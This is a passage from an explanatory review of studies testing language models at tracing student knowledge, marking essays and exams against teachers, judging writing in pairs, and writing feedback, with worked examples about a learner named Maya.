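Deep knowledge tracing was also inconsistent, with 41% of its updates across the test set going in the wrong direction. Some of these updates may have been reasonable, because a learner can make mistakes on related skills between two attempts at the same one. The update formula in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, by contrast, cannot lower an estimate after a right answer, as long as learners with the skill succeed more often than those without it.

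*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes further weaknesses of deep knowledge tracing: teachers cannot see how it reaches an estimate, and it can pick up accidental patterns in the data. The paper cites research in which deep knowledge tracing performed substantially worse on datasets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The paper's own version adds explicit rules about what counts as mastery and non-mastery. On records from sixth-grade mathematics, it predicted answers better than the ordinary network and made fewer updates in the wrong direction.

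The Llama comparison also covers only one small model on one dataset, and a question number such as "Quiz 3948" gives a language model no information about the question. The researchers chose Llama 3 8B partly because they interpreted earlier research as showing that it adapts comparatively well to learners. However, one of the studies they cite for this found no significant sign of such adaptation in that model.

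### Removing parts of the learner's context

*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) used 75 short extracts from sessions in which ten parents helped their children solve equations in a tutoring program called Lynnette. Each prompt described the problem and the child's progress, with an instruction to suggest what the parent could say next.

Borchers and Shou then removed one element at a time: the child's correct steps, the child's wrong steps, the program's suggested next step, the skills involved, or the hints. If a model uses an element, removing it should change the advice. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o generated 1,350 responses in total. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much those numbers changed.

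Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing element gave a significant change. Llama 3 70B gave different advice when the prompt left out the child's wrong steps (p = 0.035). This may be a false positive, since 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one.

The test was also hard to pass. According to the paper, the researchers compared the effect of removing an element with the distance between randomly paired responses, most of which came from different extracts. A model could have changed its advice noticeably without reaching that distance. The rest of the prompt could also contain the same information, for example in a chat message where the parent explained the child's mistake.

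The results are therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the learner, and they concern advice to parents, not estimates of mastery. The method would also suit mastery forms, where a developer could delete the 2/7 from Maya's record and check whether the model reports a different level or different misconceptions. If its report stays the same, the model did not base it on her mistake.

### Optimism on FoundationalASSIST

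The prompts in the Llama comparison left out the wording of the questions and the students' actual answers. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) supplied both in its dataset, FoundationalASSIST, which contains 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to 3,395 mathematics problems. One problem asks how many batches of a spice mix a cook can make with 9 cups of chili powder, at 3/4 cup per batch. The answer is 12, and a student who wrote 27 probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the 4.

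Four open-weight models read the histories of 500 students, each with at least 50 earlier answers, and each model made about 27,700 predictions. The table shows the models' accuracy overall, and separately for questions the students answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of right answers it predicted | Share of wrong answers it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2% | 0.559 | 68.2% | 43.4% |
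| Qwen3-Next-80B, Thinking | 55.8% | 0.555 | 63.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct | 54.0% | 0.539 | 56.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.3% | 0.512 | 85.4% | 12.6% |
| Always predict "correct" | 51.3% | 0.500 | 100% | 0% |

The best model was about five points above the trivial rule. Llama-3.3-70B looks excellent on right answers, but only because it predicted success for almost everyone. It predicted "correct" for 85.4% of the answers that were right and for 87.4% of those that were wrong, so its predictions contained essentially no information about who would succeed. (These two rates imply an overall accuracy of about 50%, slightly below the 52.3% in the paper.)

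Predicting too many correct answers hides the learners who need help. If 12 children in a class of 30 were about to get the next question wrong, a model with Llama's rates would flag about four children, and only one or two of them would be among the 12. The other ten or eleven of the 12 would appear to be doing fine.

The errors would also fall mainly on the weakest learners. If Llama's rates were the same for every child, its predictions would be right 71% of the time for a child who answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 27% for a child who answers 20% correctly. In a strong class, the model's average accuracy would look respectable, so a school that checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

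Worden and colleagues suggest that the models tend to predict correct answers because their training text contains mostly correct solutions. The marking rules may also have contributed. ASSISTments counted an answer as wrong if the student asked for a hint first, even when the final answer was right. The models therefore had to predict requests for help as well as mistakes.

### What the low scores can and cannot show

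The trivial rule's accuracy of 51.3% results from how Worden and colleagues chose the test questions. Students got 61.5% of all questions in the dataset right, but the researchers took the first right answer and the first wrong one from each run of ten consecutive problems, where both existed. Strong and weak students therefore contributed similar mixtures of right and wrong answers, so estimating a student's overall ability did little to improve a model's predictions. The model had to predict which questions a particular student would miss, which is harder.

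The language models were poor at the task, but the results do not show that a specialised program would have done better on this sample. The comparison did not include a deep knowledge tracing network, and such networks also do worse on balanced data.

Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 did not improve their predictions, and the AUC stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. The balanced sample may explain part of this, because a long history is most useful for showing how strong a student is overall. The test did not include records as short as Maya's or measure whether the models' confidence grew with the evidence.

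The prompt also asked each model to state whether the student had mastered the skill, as "true" or "false". The researchers did not evaluate these verdicts and scored only predictions they could check against real answers. A school that uses such a form would receive a mastery verdict whose accuracy had not been tested.

Predicting a student's exact answer was harder still. When the student's answer was wrong, the best model predicted it 13.5% of the time, while Llama did so 3.7% of the time. Models did better when asked about students in general. The best model identified the wrong option students chose most often in multiple-choice problems 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random guessing.

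The models could thus identify common mistakes to some extent but were much worse at predicting which mistake a given child would make. When a form has a field for Maya's misconceptions, a model can easily fill it with one that is common among children her age, whether or not she has it.

### Eedi's comparison

*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with specialised programs on the same student records. Three of the four researchers work for Eedi, a company that runs a mathematics platform and built the program that came first. The specialised programs learned from the records of 12,800 students. The researchers tested all the models on other students. Each student's first ten answers served only as history, and the models predicted the next 40.

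F1 here is the average of two scores, one for predicting right answers and one for wrong answers. A rule that always predicts "correct" would have an F1 of 0.40.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi's specialised model | 72.8% | 0.674 |
| SAKT, a specialised model from 2019 | 72.7% | 0.669 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 |
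| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.579 |
| Llama 1B, untuned | 33.5% | 0.251 |

A baseline that used no personal data scored 66.5%. The paper describes it as using the average success rate on each question, but the figure equals the overall share of right answers, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well. The two untuned commercial models and Qwen did not beat the baseline, scoring between 58.6% and 66.5%. Untuned Llama 1B scored lower still, partly because it often failed to answer "Yes" or "No" as instructed.

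GPT-4o mini was much less accurate than Gemini but had a higher F1, so it balanced predictions of success and failure better. A model that predicts more failures can be more useful to a teacher who wants to find struggling learners, even if it is less accurate. A school should therefore ask any supplier what share of students' wrong answers its system predicts, and how many of its warnings are false.

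Eedi has a commercial interest in the result, but its model beat SAKT, which other researchers developed, by only 0.1 percentage points. The leading programs were all trained on other students' answers to the same questions. This let them learn how hard children found each question, while an untuned language model had to judge difficulty from the wording.

The result for fine-tuned Llama 1B supports that explanation. It has only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), yet after training on student records it beat every larger untuned model and came within two points of the best performer. The specialised programs are still much cheaper. For 100,000 students with 40 predictions each, Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate a yearly cost of less than $2 for a specialised program and between about $1,200 and $25,000 for the language models.

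### Newer models and more room to reason

A fair objection to these tests is that they used small, older or open-weight models. Two of them also left almost no room for reasoning, because the Llama comparison required a single-token answer and Eedi's prompt required "Yes" or "No". The experiments on answer formats showed that this can sharply lower a model's accuracy on hard problems.

A lack of reasoning does not explain the results on FoundationalASSIST. Worden and colleagues let the models write up to 32,768 tokens before answering. The Thinking version of Qwen, which reasons at length, was only 1.8 points more accurate than the ordinary version.

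In a doctoral dissertation, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, Karbasi (2026) tested two commercial OpenAI models with prompts that asked them to reason about the student. The reasoning model o3 had an AUC of 0.61 on one ASSISTments dataset, and GPT-4.1-mini had 0.63 and 0.64 on two others. These scores are better than chance but well below what specialised networks usually achieve. They are not directly comparable with the networks' scores, because Karbasi used only ten students per dataset and balanced each student's right and wrong answers.

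The results varied widely between students. For one student, o3's AUC was 0.16, so it usually gave a higher chance of success to questions the student got wrong than to those they got right.

A confident prediction can rest on little evidence. In one of the printed explanations, GPT-4.1-mini gave a student a 95% chance of solving (−10) + (−8), citing two earlier right answers on the same skill, 19 + (−15) and 9 + (−8). The explanation included the caveat that adding two negative numbers is slightly different. The student got the problem right, but Karbasi chose the example from the most confident correct predictions. With the prior, guess rate and slip rate used for Maya, two right answers would give an 83% chance of answering the next question correctly.

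Karbasi ran these tests in April 2026. A brief search of research papers in December 2026 found no next-answer tests of general-purpose models released late that year. Jin and colleagues' EduGraph study used newer models, but it tested whether they could name a learner's difficulty, not whether they could predict the next answer. Newer models may well do better, but greater skill at mathematics alone would not be enough, because solving 1/3 + 1/4 does not reveal how often ten-year-olds get it wrong.

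### Adding the records of similar learners

Putting other learners' records in the prompt can give a language model this missing information. *RAG-KT*, which writes reports from answer histories, finds the students most similar to the learner among about 34,000. It compares students by their results on related topics, their estimated ability and how closely the topics they have studied relate to the next question. The prompt then contains the learner's results and those of the similar students.

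On ASSISTments records from 2009, a method that only prompted a language model had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.82 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.86 for DeepSeek-R1 with retrieved records. The best specialised network reached 0.84, so DeepSeek-R1's lead over specialised programs was small. On the two other datasets, its lead was about one percentage point.

In *MERIT*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also combine an untuned language model with a store of learner records, and report better predictions than earlier methods. But the language model may not be the main reason for such gains. In *CaRe-KT*, Mohammadi, Berahmand and colleagues (2026) built a specialised network that retrieves other learners' records but does not use a language model to make predictions. It also outperformed earlier specialised models, and it performed well for learners with short histories.

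Retrieving the records of similar learners is most attractive for new learners, whose own answers provide little evidence. In Bayesian terms, the retrieved records supply a prior. But Maya's four answers are also little evidence for deciding which learners are similar to her. The resulting estimate would mostly describe children with records like hers, and a report should present it that way, not as something Maya has shown.

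### Reading conversations

Language models have a clearer advantage when the evidence is in words. In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B read tutor-student conversations and predicted whether the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly.

The method asks the model for one word about the student, "GOOD" or "BAD", and one about the question, "HARD" or "EASY". It uses the scores the model gives these words before choosing one. Subtracting the score for "BAD" from that for "GOOD" gives an estimate of ability, θ. Subtracting the score for "EASY" from that for "HARD" gives an estimate of difficulty, d. The probability of a right answer is then:

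P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

The number α, which the system learns from data, sets how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. If α is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 0.8, the probability is 0.69. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so these probabilities match students' real answers more closely.

On real conversations from Eedi, this system had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for deep knowledge tracing. On a second collection, in which GPT-3.5 played the students, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.63. The specialised networks received only question labels, skill labels and a record of right and wrong answers, so they could not use anything else the students wrote. Language models labelled the replies as correct or incorrect, so some predictions counted as right may match marking errors.

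In *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (Duan, Woodhead and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 finds the points in a conversation where the tutor sets a mathematical task and rewrites each task as a self-contained question. The system also records whether the student replied correctly. A separate learner model, based on deep knowledge tracing, then combines these replies with the student's ordinary answers to estimate ability.

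The system also uses the tutor's behaviour as evidence of difficulty. The next task should be easier if the student fails a task and the tutor breaks it into smaller steps, and harder if the student succeeds and the tutor asks for a justification. Duan and colleagues tested the system on conversations with human tutors at Eedi and with an AI tutor at Khan Academy, and report that it made better predictions than the methods they compared it with.

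For Maya, such a system could use a conversation about how she got 2/7. She might add the fractions correctly once a tutor asks her to find a common denominator, but be unable to explain why she needs one. A record of right and wrong answers to the original exercise would show neither fact. The estimate would still depend on the language model marking her replies correctly, so a developer would need to compare its marks with teachers' marks before relying on the estimate.

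## Comparisons with teachers' marks and rubric scores

The usual way to check a model's marks is to have a teacher mark the same work. In recent studies the two sets of marks were often correlated, but many of the models marked too high, particularly on weak work. Even close agreement with a teacher shows only that the model can mark, not what can be inferred about the learner from the mark.

### Measuring agreement

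Researchers use four main measures. The correlation, r, shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, and reaches 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two marks, ignoring its direction. The bias is the average gap with its direction kept, so a positive bias means that the model is more generous than the teacher. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the gaps with those that random pairing of the two markers' marks would produce:

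kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap under random pairing)

A kappa of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the difference between the two scores, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one.

Suppose a teacher and three invented models each mark the same five answers out of 10.

| Marker | Marks | r | Mean absolute error | Bias | Weighted kappa |
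|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | – | – | – | – |
| Generous model | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.94 |
| Cautious model | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Erratic model | 3, 1, 5, 9, 7 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.80 |

The generous model's marks correlate perfectly with the teacher's, but every mark is one point too high. With a pass mark of 4, it would pass a student whom the teacher failed. The cautious model also has a perfect correlation, and its bias is zero, but it gives the weakest answer two marks too many and the strongest two too few. Its kappa is the same as the erratic model's. A school could correct the generous model's marks by subtracting a point and the cautious model's by spreading them out, but no simple adjustment would correct the erratic model's.

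### How far teachers agree with each other

The table treats the teacher's marks as correct, but a second teacher might have marked the same answers differently. *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes a study in which 28 markers graded the same programming assignments. On some criteria, their agreement was close to random.

Such disagreement limits how closely even an ideal marker could match a teacher's marks. Suppose two teachers' marks correlate at 0.7 and their errors are independent. Under classical test theory, a marker who always gave the true mark would correlate with either teacher at √0.7, or about 0.84. A model whose marks correlated with one teacher's at 0.75 would agree with that teacher better than the other teacher does. Researchers need at least two teachers' marks for the same work to know whether a model has reached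 this level.

Han and Zheng (2026) compared a system called AutoMarkGPT with four human raters on 97 assignments. The system was more consistent than the raters and generally gave higher marks. The raters varied partly because they read the rubric differently and came from different professional backgrounds.

### Three models and one instructor

Zhao and colleagues used 3,041 answers that 79 computer science students gave to 50 open-ended questions. An instructor had marked each answer from 0 to 10 and written a comment. Three inexpensive commercial models then marked the same answers without access to the instructor's marks.

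| Model | r | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.81 | 1.39 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-flash | 0.79 | 1.61 | +1.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 1.22 | +0.06 |

The correlations for Qwen and DeepSeek are almost the same, but Qwen gave 1.8 points more on average for the same answer. Gemini had almost no bias because its generous and harsh marks cancelled out, but its marks still differed from the instructor's by 1.22 points on average.

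The bias also depended on the topic, so adjusting each model's marks by a fixed amount would not fully correct it. DeepSeek was 1.16 points too strict on software architecture but 0.32 points too generous on Spring Boot, a toolkit for building web services. Qwen was 2.27 points too generous on Spring Boot. All three models came closest to the instructor's marks on software testing, where the course teaches a fixed procedure, and were less accurate on topics that call for judgement about design.

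Only one instructor marked each answer, so the study cannot show whether a second instructor would have achieved a higher or lower correlation than 0.8. The three models can still be compared with each other because the study used the same instructor's marks for all of them.

### Rubric scores that overlap

The models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology largely repeated one another, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the other scores predict a given one. The factor for Qwen's coverage score was 44.6, meaning that its reasoning and terminology scores together predicted about 98% of the variation in coverage.

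A teacher deciding whether a student needs help with reasoning or with technical vocabulary would learn little more from these scores than from the total. DeepSeek's terminology score had a slightly negative relationship with the instructor's mark once the researchers took its other two scores into account.

Some of the overlap is probably real, since students who cover a topic fully also tend to explain it well. The instructor gave only a total mark, so nobody knows how much a human's separate scores would have overlapped. Zhao and colleagues cite other research in which models scoring several criteria tended to give them all similar scores. A developer could check for this by writing answers that are strong on one criterion and weak on another, such as a complete answer full of misused terms, and seeing whether the model scores the two criteria differently.

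### Comments on the weakest answers

Zhao and colleagues also compared the instructor's comments with the models' comments. The table shows how many comments contained each element, for all answers and for those the instructor had marked from 0 to 2.

| Element | Instructor, all | Models, all | Instructor, weakest | Models, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 63.7% | 78–87% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
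| A misconception | 15.0% | 5–7% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion for improvement | 15.8% | 75–92% | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The instructor pointed out misconceptions twice as often on the weakest answers as on answers overall, but the models pointed them out at about the same rate on both. The models mainly listed what an answer had left out and suggested improvements. A student who has misunderstood a concept may respond to such comments by adding material, without learning that the original idea was wrong. About half of the models' comments on the weakest answers included praise, and their average tone was positive, while the instructor's was slightly negative.

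The models' suggestions count in their favour, as the instructor hardly ever offered any to the weakest students. The comparison of misconceptions also has weaknesses. A program classified the comments by looking for wording such as "incorrect" or "confus", so it would have missed a misconception described in other words. It counted "correctly" as a sign of praise, even though a comment can use the word without praising the student. The models' comments were also shorter, averaging 23 to 28 words against the instructor's 59.

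The form may also have contributed, because it had fields for coverage, reasoning, terminology and transfer of learning but none for misconceptions. Maya's form had the opposite fault of requiring two misconceptions. A model given an optional field might have reported more, though a teacher would still need to check whether they were real.

### University essays

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university on seven criteria. Newspapers covering the research in August 2026 reported that AI marks students' essays higher than humans do, but the findings are more complicated.

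Each version marked the essays in four ways. In the first, it received only an essay and the rubric. In the second, it received the essays one after another in the same chat. In the other two, it also received human marks, either alone or with the markers' feedback. Seven of the eight combinations of version and method gave a higher average mark than the human markers' 66.1, and six of these differences were statistically significant.

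The way the researchers supplied the essays mattered more than which version of ChatGPT they used. When GPT-5.1 was given only the rubric and an essay, its marks averaged 3.6 points below the human markers'. When it marked the essays in one continuing chat, with the same rubric, its marks averaged 7.3 points above theirs. That would move the average essay from an upper second to a first, the top class of a British degree. Kay and colleagues could not explain the rise. Showing the models human marks and feedback improved their marking only modestly and inconsistently.

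The models marked like the cautious model in the example above, which is a larger problem that the average does not show. According to the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 16 points more than a human to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 13 points fewer to one the human marked at 80. The 30-point gap between the two essays would shrink to about one point.

Part of this shrinkage would occur with any second marker. Essays marked at 50 are more likely than average to have had a harsh marker, so another human would probably mark them somewhat higher. If two humans' marks correlated at 0.6 and had the same spread, the second would give these essays about 56 on average. Chance can therefore account for some of the 16 points, but probably not most of them. Kay and colleagues could not measure this effect directly because each essay had only one human marker. They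 recommend comparing models with a consensus of several markers.

GPT-4o's marks differed more from the human marks on individual criteria than overall. In the continuing chat, it marked content 16.1 points higher than the humans on average. On organisation, its marks for individual essays ranged from 37 points below the human marks to 40 above. Errors on different criteria partly cancelled out in the total, so a school that checked only overall marks would miss them, even though students would see the separate scores.

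A larger study suggests that stronger models and better prompts do not stop models from pulling marks towards the middle. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the University of Cambridge, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 kinds of prompt with each model, including some that described the expected spread of marks and warned against bunching them. Every model still marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high.

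Agreement also varied widely between universities. The models' combined marks put an essay in the same degree class as the human marks 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. At Cambridge, the weighted kappa of 0.61 was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers. At the other two universities it was 0.42 and 0.33, well below that. Good agreement at one university is therefore weak evidence of good agreement at another, even in the same subject.

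The three models agreed with one another more than with the human markers. The models may have been right and the humans inconsistent, or the models may share the same faults. All three responded more than the humans did to stylistic features such as length and vocabulary, which supports the second explanation. A school that uses one model to check another's marks should not treat it as an independent second marker.

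### A handwritten exam, marked twice

A model can mark consistently and still give different marks from a teacher. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) measured consistency and agreement with a teacher separately. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets a model open files and carry out a long task by itself. Running Claude Opus 4.6, it marked 60 handwritten computer graphics exams from a Saudi university in about 45 minutes. The exams were in a mixture of Arabic and English and were marked out of 20.

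AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, had already marked some of the papers without seeing the model's marks. On 20 of them, the correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.97, the mean absolute error 0.85 marks and the bias +0.68. But AlGhamdi calculated these figures after comparing the two sets and correcting apparent mistakes. The corrections changed 18 marks for individual questions or parts of questions, and eight of them raised the human mark to match the model's.

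On another 15 papers, AlGhamdi made no such corrections. The correlation was still 0.95, but the mean absolute error was 1.45 marks and the bias +1.18. These were different papers, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference, but these figures are a better guide to what a teacher would see before checking anything.

Claude Code marked these 15 papers again a week later. The intraclass correlation was 0.96, which means that repeated marks for the same paper differed much less than marks for different papers. The two runs differed by 0.78 marks per paper on average and by at most two marks. Both runs gave marks that were too high, by 1.18 the first time and about 1.36 the second, so averaging them would not have removed the bias.

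In the essay studies, too, consistency did not make the models' marks agree better with human marks. When the OpRaise researchers had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Claude and Gemini gave identical marks at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. Kay and colleagues found that ChatGPT's overall marks were also fairly stable, although GPT-5.1 was less consistent than the older GPT-4o.

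On the handwritten exam, agreement was nearly perfect for multiple-choice questions (kappa 0.98) and lower for the other question types (0.65 to 0.74). Marks for drawings were the least stable on re-marking, with only 5 of 15 papers receiving the same mark both times.

Two questions that asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about refresh rates and frame rates had kappas of just 0.26 and 0.15. The model tended to give marks for correct definitions of the terms, even when the student had not addressed the advice. The low kappas may overstate the disagreement, because the two markers gave the same mark about as often as on some questions with much higher kappas. The model's tendency to reward definitions still matters to a teacher who wants to know whether students understand the terms or have only memorised them.

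### How common generous marking is

Language models are not consistently more generous than human markers. DeepSeek was stricter than the Spanish instructor, and GPT-5.1 was stricter than the British markers when it had only the rubric and an essay. AlGhamdi also cites a comparison of 4,315 essays in which the models gave lower marks than the human raters.

A detailed rubric sometimes helps. In another study that AlGhamdi cites, ChatGPT marked medical students' short answers too generously until the researchers added a rubric for each question, which removed the bias. But Claude Code still marked too generously when it had a full marking scheme, so a school would have to check how a rubric affects marking on its own questions.

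The two essay studies agree more closely on how models mark the weakest essays. Even a model that is unbiased on average will mark a poor essay too high if it bunches its marks in the middle. This can hide the learners who need help, as can predicting too many right answers.

### Judging pairs instead of giving marks

The most favourable results come from comparative judgement, a way of marking in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better. After many such decisions, a statistical model gives each piece a score, choosing the scores that best fit all the decisions. The usual formula has the same form as the one for predicting answers in tutoring conversations, with the two pieces' scores in place of ability and difficulty. If two pieces have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being judged better. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring piece's chance to 73%.

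No More Marking, which sells this service to schools, first had language models mark each piece of writing on its own. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus, so the organisation switched to having them compare pieces in pairs. In one assessment of about 70,000 pieces by secondary pupils in Britain, teachers made 133,983 decisions and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. The organisation reports that human judges typically agree with each other about as often.

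Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 83% is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Only 324 decisions involved a serious disagreement, of more than 80 points on a scale running from about 300 to 700. No More Marking attributes all the largest disagreements to human error, such as a teacher undervaluing a good piece in poor handwriting, but its own staff made that assessment.

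Better evidence comes from pupils who took two assessments. *Updates from our AI assessment projects* describes about 23,000 children whose writing teachers had judged in Year 2 and who took a similar assessment eight months later, in Year 3. The Year 3 scores correlated highly with the Year 2 scores whether humans or AI had done the judging. Scores from human comparisons routinely correlate at above 0.7 between assessments, compared with 0.5 when the AI gave marks directly. The direct-marking trial came earlier, so better models may explain part of the improvement.

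Comparing pairs may be easier than direct marking because the marker only has to judge how good each piece is. Direct marking also requires knowing what a 6 out of 10 looks like at that school and for that age. Teachers learn these standards from experience and from each other. A rubric that separates "good" from "excellent" and "outstanding" does little to explain them, and Kay and colleagues suspect that such wording contributed to the bunching of ChatGPT's marks.

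The generous and cautious models invented at the start of this section put all ten pairs of answers in the same order as the teacher, because adding a mark to every answer or narrowing the range of marks does not change which answer is better. The erratic model gets two pairs wrong. Comparing answers in pairs therefore removes two of the faults that researchers found in essay marking, but it does not help if a model ranks an answer higher for the wrong reason, such as its length.

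No More Marking tested an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 398 comparisons and found that swapping the order of the two stories changed 23% of the decisions. Adding a line that presented a story as an expert's choice could also reverse the decision. *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that models had become cheap enough for the organisation to have each piece judged many times, which helps to weed out inconsistent decisions. Handwriting was the main remaining weakness. The AI sometimes improved a child's sentences while transcribing them, so the judges compared text the child had not written.

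Agreement was lower in history, at 77%, where judges must also consider whether the content is right. In Year 3, pupils whose schools used AI judges had the same average score as other pupils, 493, but their scores were slightly less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 instead of 46. Schools chose whether to use AI, so differences between the schools may have affected the comparison.

A ranking also has no built-in standard. Maya's work could rank first in a class where nobody, including her, can add fractions. Someone still has to decide which score is good enough. Schools that prepare pupils for national exams often need marks based on the official criteria. No More Marking has developed a separate service for them, *Double Marker*, and piloted it in 14 schools in the summer of 2026.

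### From an agreed mark to a claim about the learner

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, Williamson (2026) writes that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), both leaders at the company No More Marking, accept this limit in *The black box of AI assessment*. They give the example of a ten-word spelling test, which different markers would almost always score the same but which would show little about how well a child writes.

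Agreement between a model and a teacher supports only one of Kane's four inferences, scoring. The two could agree perfectly on Maya's four sums, or on Benny's decimal multiplications, without showing whether either child had mastered the skill.

A model can also match a teacher's mark without having evidence for the comments it writes beside the mark. Two markers may both give an answer 4 out of 10 for different reasons, and if only one of them noticed a misconception, the learner would get different advice from each.

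Unlike the other studies, No More Marking's comparison of Year 2 and Year 3 scores tests whether a result still holds for a new piece of writing months later. However, it covers only how pupils rank against each other, not whether any of them has reached a particular standard.

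## Checks of written comments and reports against the student's work

Several research groups have tested models' written comments by comparing individual sentences or messages with what the student did. The error rates they found range from 0.1% of tutoring messages to about a quarter of the sentences in comments on project reports, partly because the groups counted different things as errors.

### Sorting the errors

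Suppose a model writes a short report on Maya from her four typed answers alone, three right and one wrong.

| Statement in the report | Relation to the evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya got three of the four sums right." | Supported | The answers show it |
| "She made a mistake in 1/3 + 1/6." | Contradicted by her work | She got that sum right |
| "She can add fractions with the same denominator." | Neither supported nor contradicted | None of the four sums had equal denominators |
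| "She worked carefully." | Neither supported nor contradicted | The model has no working or timings |
| "The common denominator of 1/3 and 1/4 is 7." | Wrong subject matter | 7 is not a multiple of 3 or 4; 12 is |

Anyone with the answer sheet can catch the false statement about 1/3 + 1/6. A reader who knows fractions can check the claim about 7 without seeing Maya's work. The remarks about equal denominators and careful work are harder to check because the reader has to know exactly what information the model received.

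*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a framework for reviewing AI feedback automatically, describes a similar scheme. The scheme covers feedback that conflicts with the student's work or the task, with itself, or with facts about the subject. It adds self-contradiction but leaves out statements that the work can neither confirm nor refute.

### Comments on project reports

An early check of this kind, *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, July 2024), compared two systems that commented on graduate students' reports about software projects. The researchers fine-tuned BART, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4, on 434 reports and the instructor's comments on them. They gave GPT-4 five pairs of reports and comments in its prompt, then tested both systems on reports outside the training set.

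Two people read the comments sentence by sentence. They labelled a sentence as hallucinated if it contradicted the student's report or if they could not confirm it from the report. They ignored all other aspects of quality.

| System | Contradicted | Neither supported nor contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

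For example, one comment advised a student to add a table of contents to a report that already had one. Another criticised the size of the screenshots, although the system had received only text. A third said the code should be in a larger font. The font was small, but the system could not have known this, so the researchers counted the sentence as hallucinated.

The label also covered some sentences that made no claim about the student's work, such as an irrelevant suggestion to include mock-ups, so the rates somewhat overstate how common false claims about the work were. But GPT-4 tended to begin by summarising the report, which lowered its error rate by adding accurate sentences of little use to the student. If a third of its sentences were accurate summaries, the error rate among the rest would be 35%.

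In a larger set of 250 comments from the BART system, about 29% of the 1,430 sentences contained hallucinated content. A student reading a whole comment would see about 1.7 such sentences on average.

Jia and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinated sentences automatically. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of only 0.49 on these sentences, which rose to 0.57 after fine-tuning on human labels. Newer models would probably do better. The two human readers also disagreed at times, with a kappa of 0.69.

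### A statistics exam with the solutions supplied

A model should make fewer mistakes if it has the correct answers. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined a 38-question mock exam in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich. The exam software sent GPT-4 each question, the instructor's solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments for 70 students.

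One researcher, who also marks the real exam, read every comment, and another checked those the first had flagged. They looked for anything that could mislead or confuse a student in a first statistics course. They found at least one error in 167 comments (6.99%).

The 70 students received an average of 34 comments each, and 167 comments (7%) were faulty, or about 2.4 per student. The error rate was about 11% for comments on wrong answers and 2.6% for comments on right ones. If these rates applied equally to everyone, the students who most needed the explanations would receive a larger number of faulty comments. A student with 30 wrong answers out of 38 would receive about 3.5, and one with eight wrong answers about 1.7.

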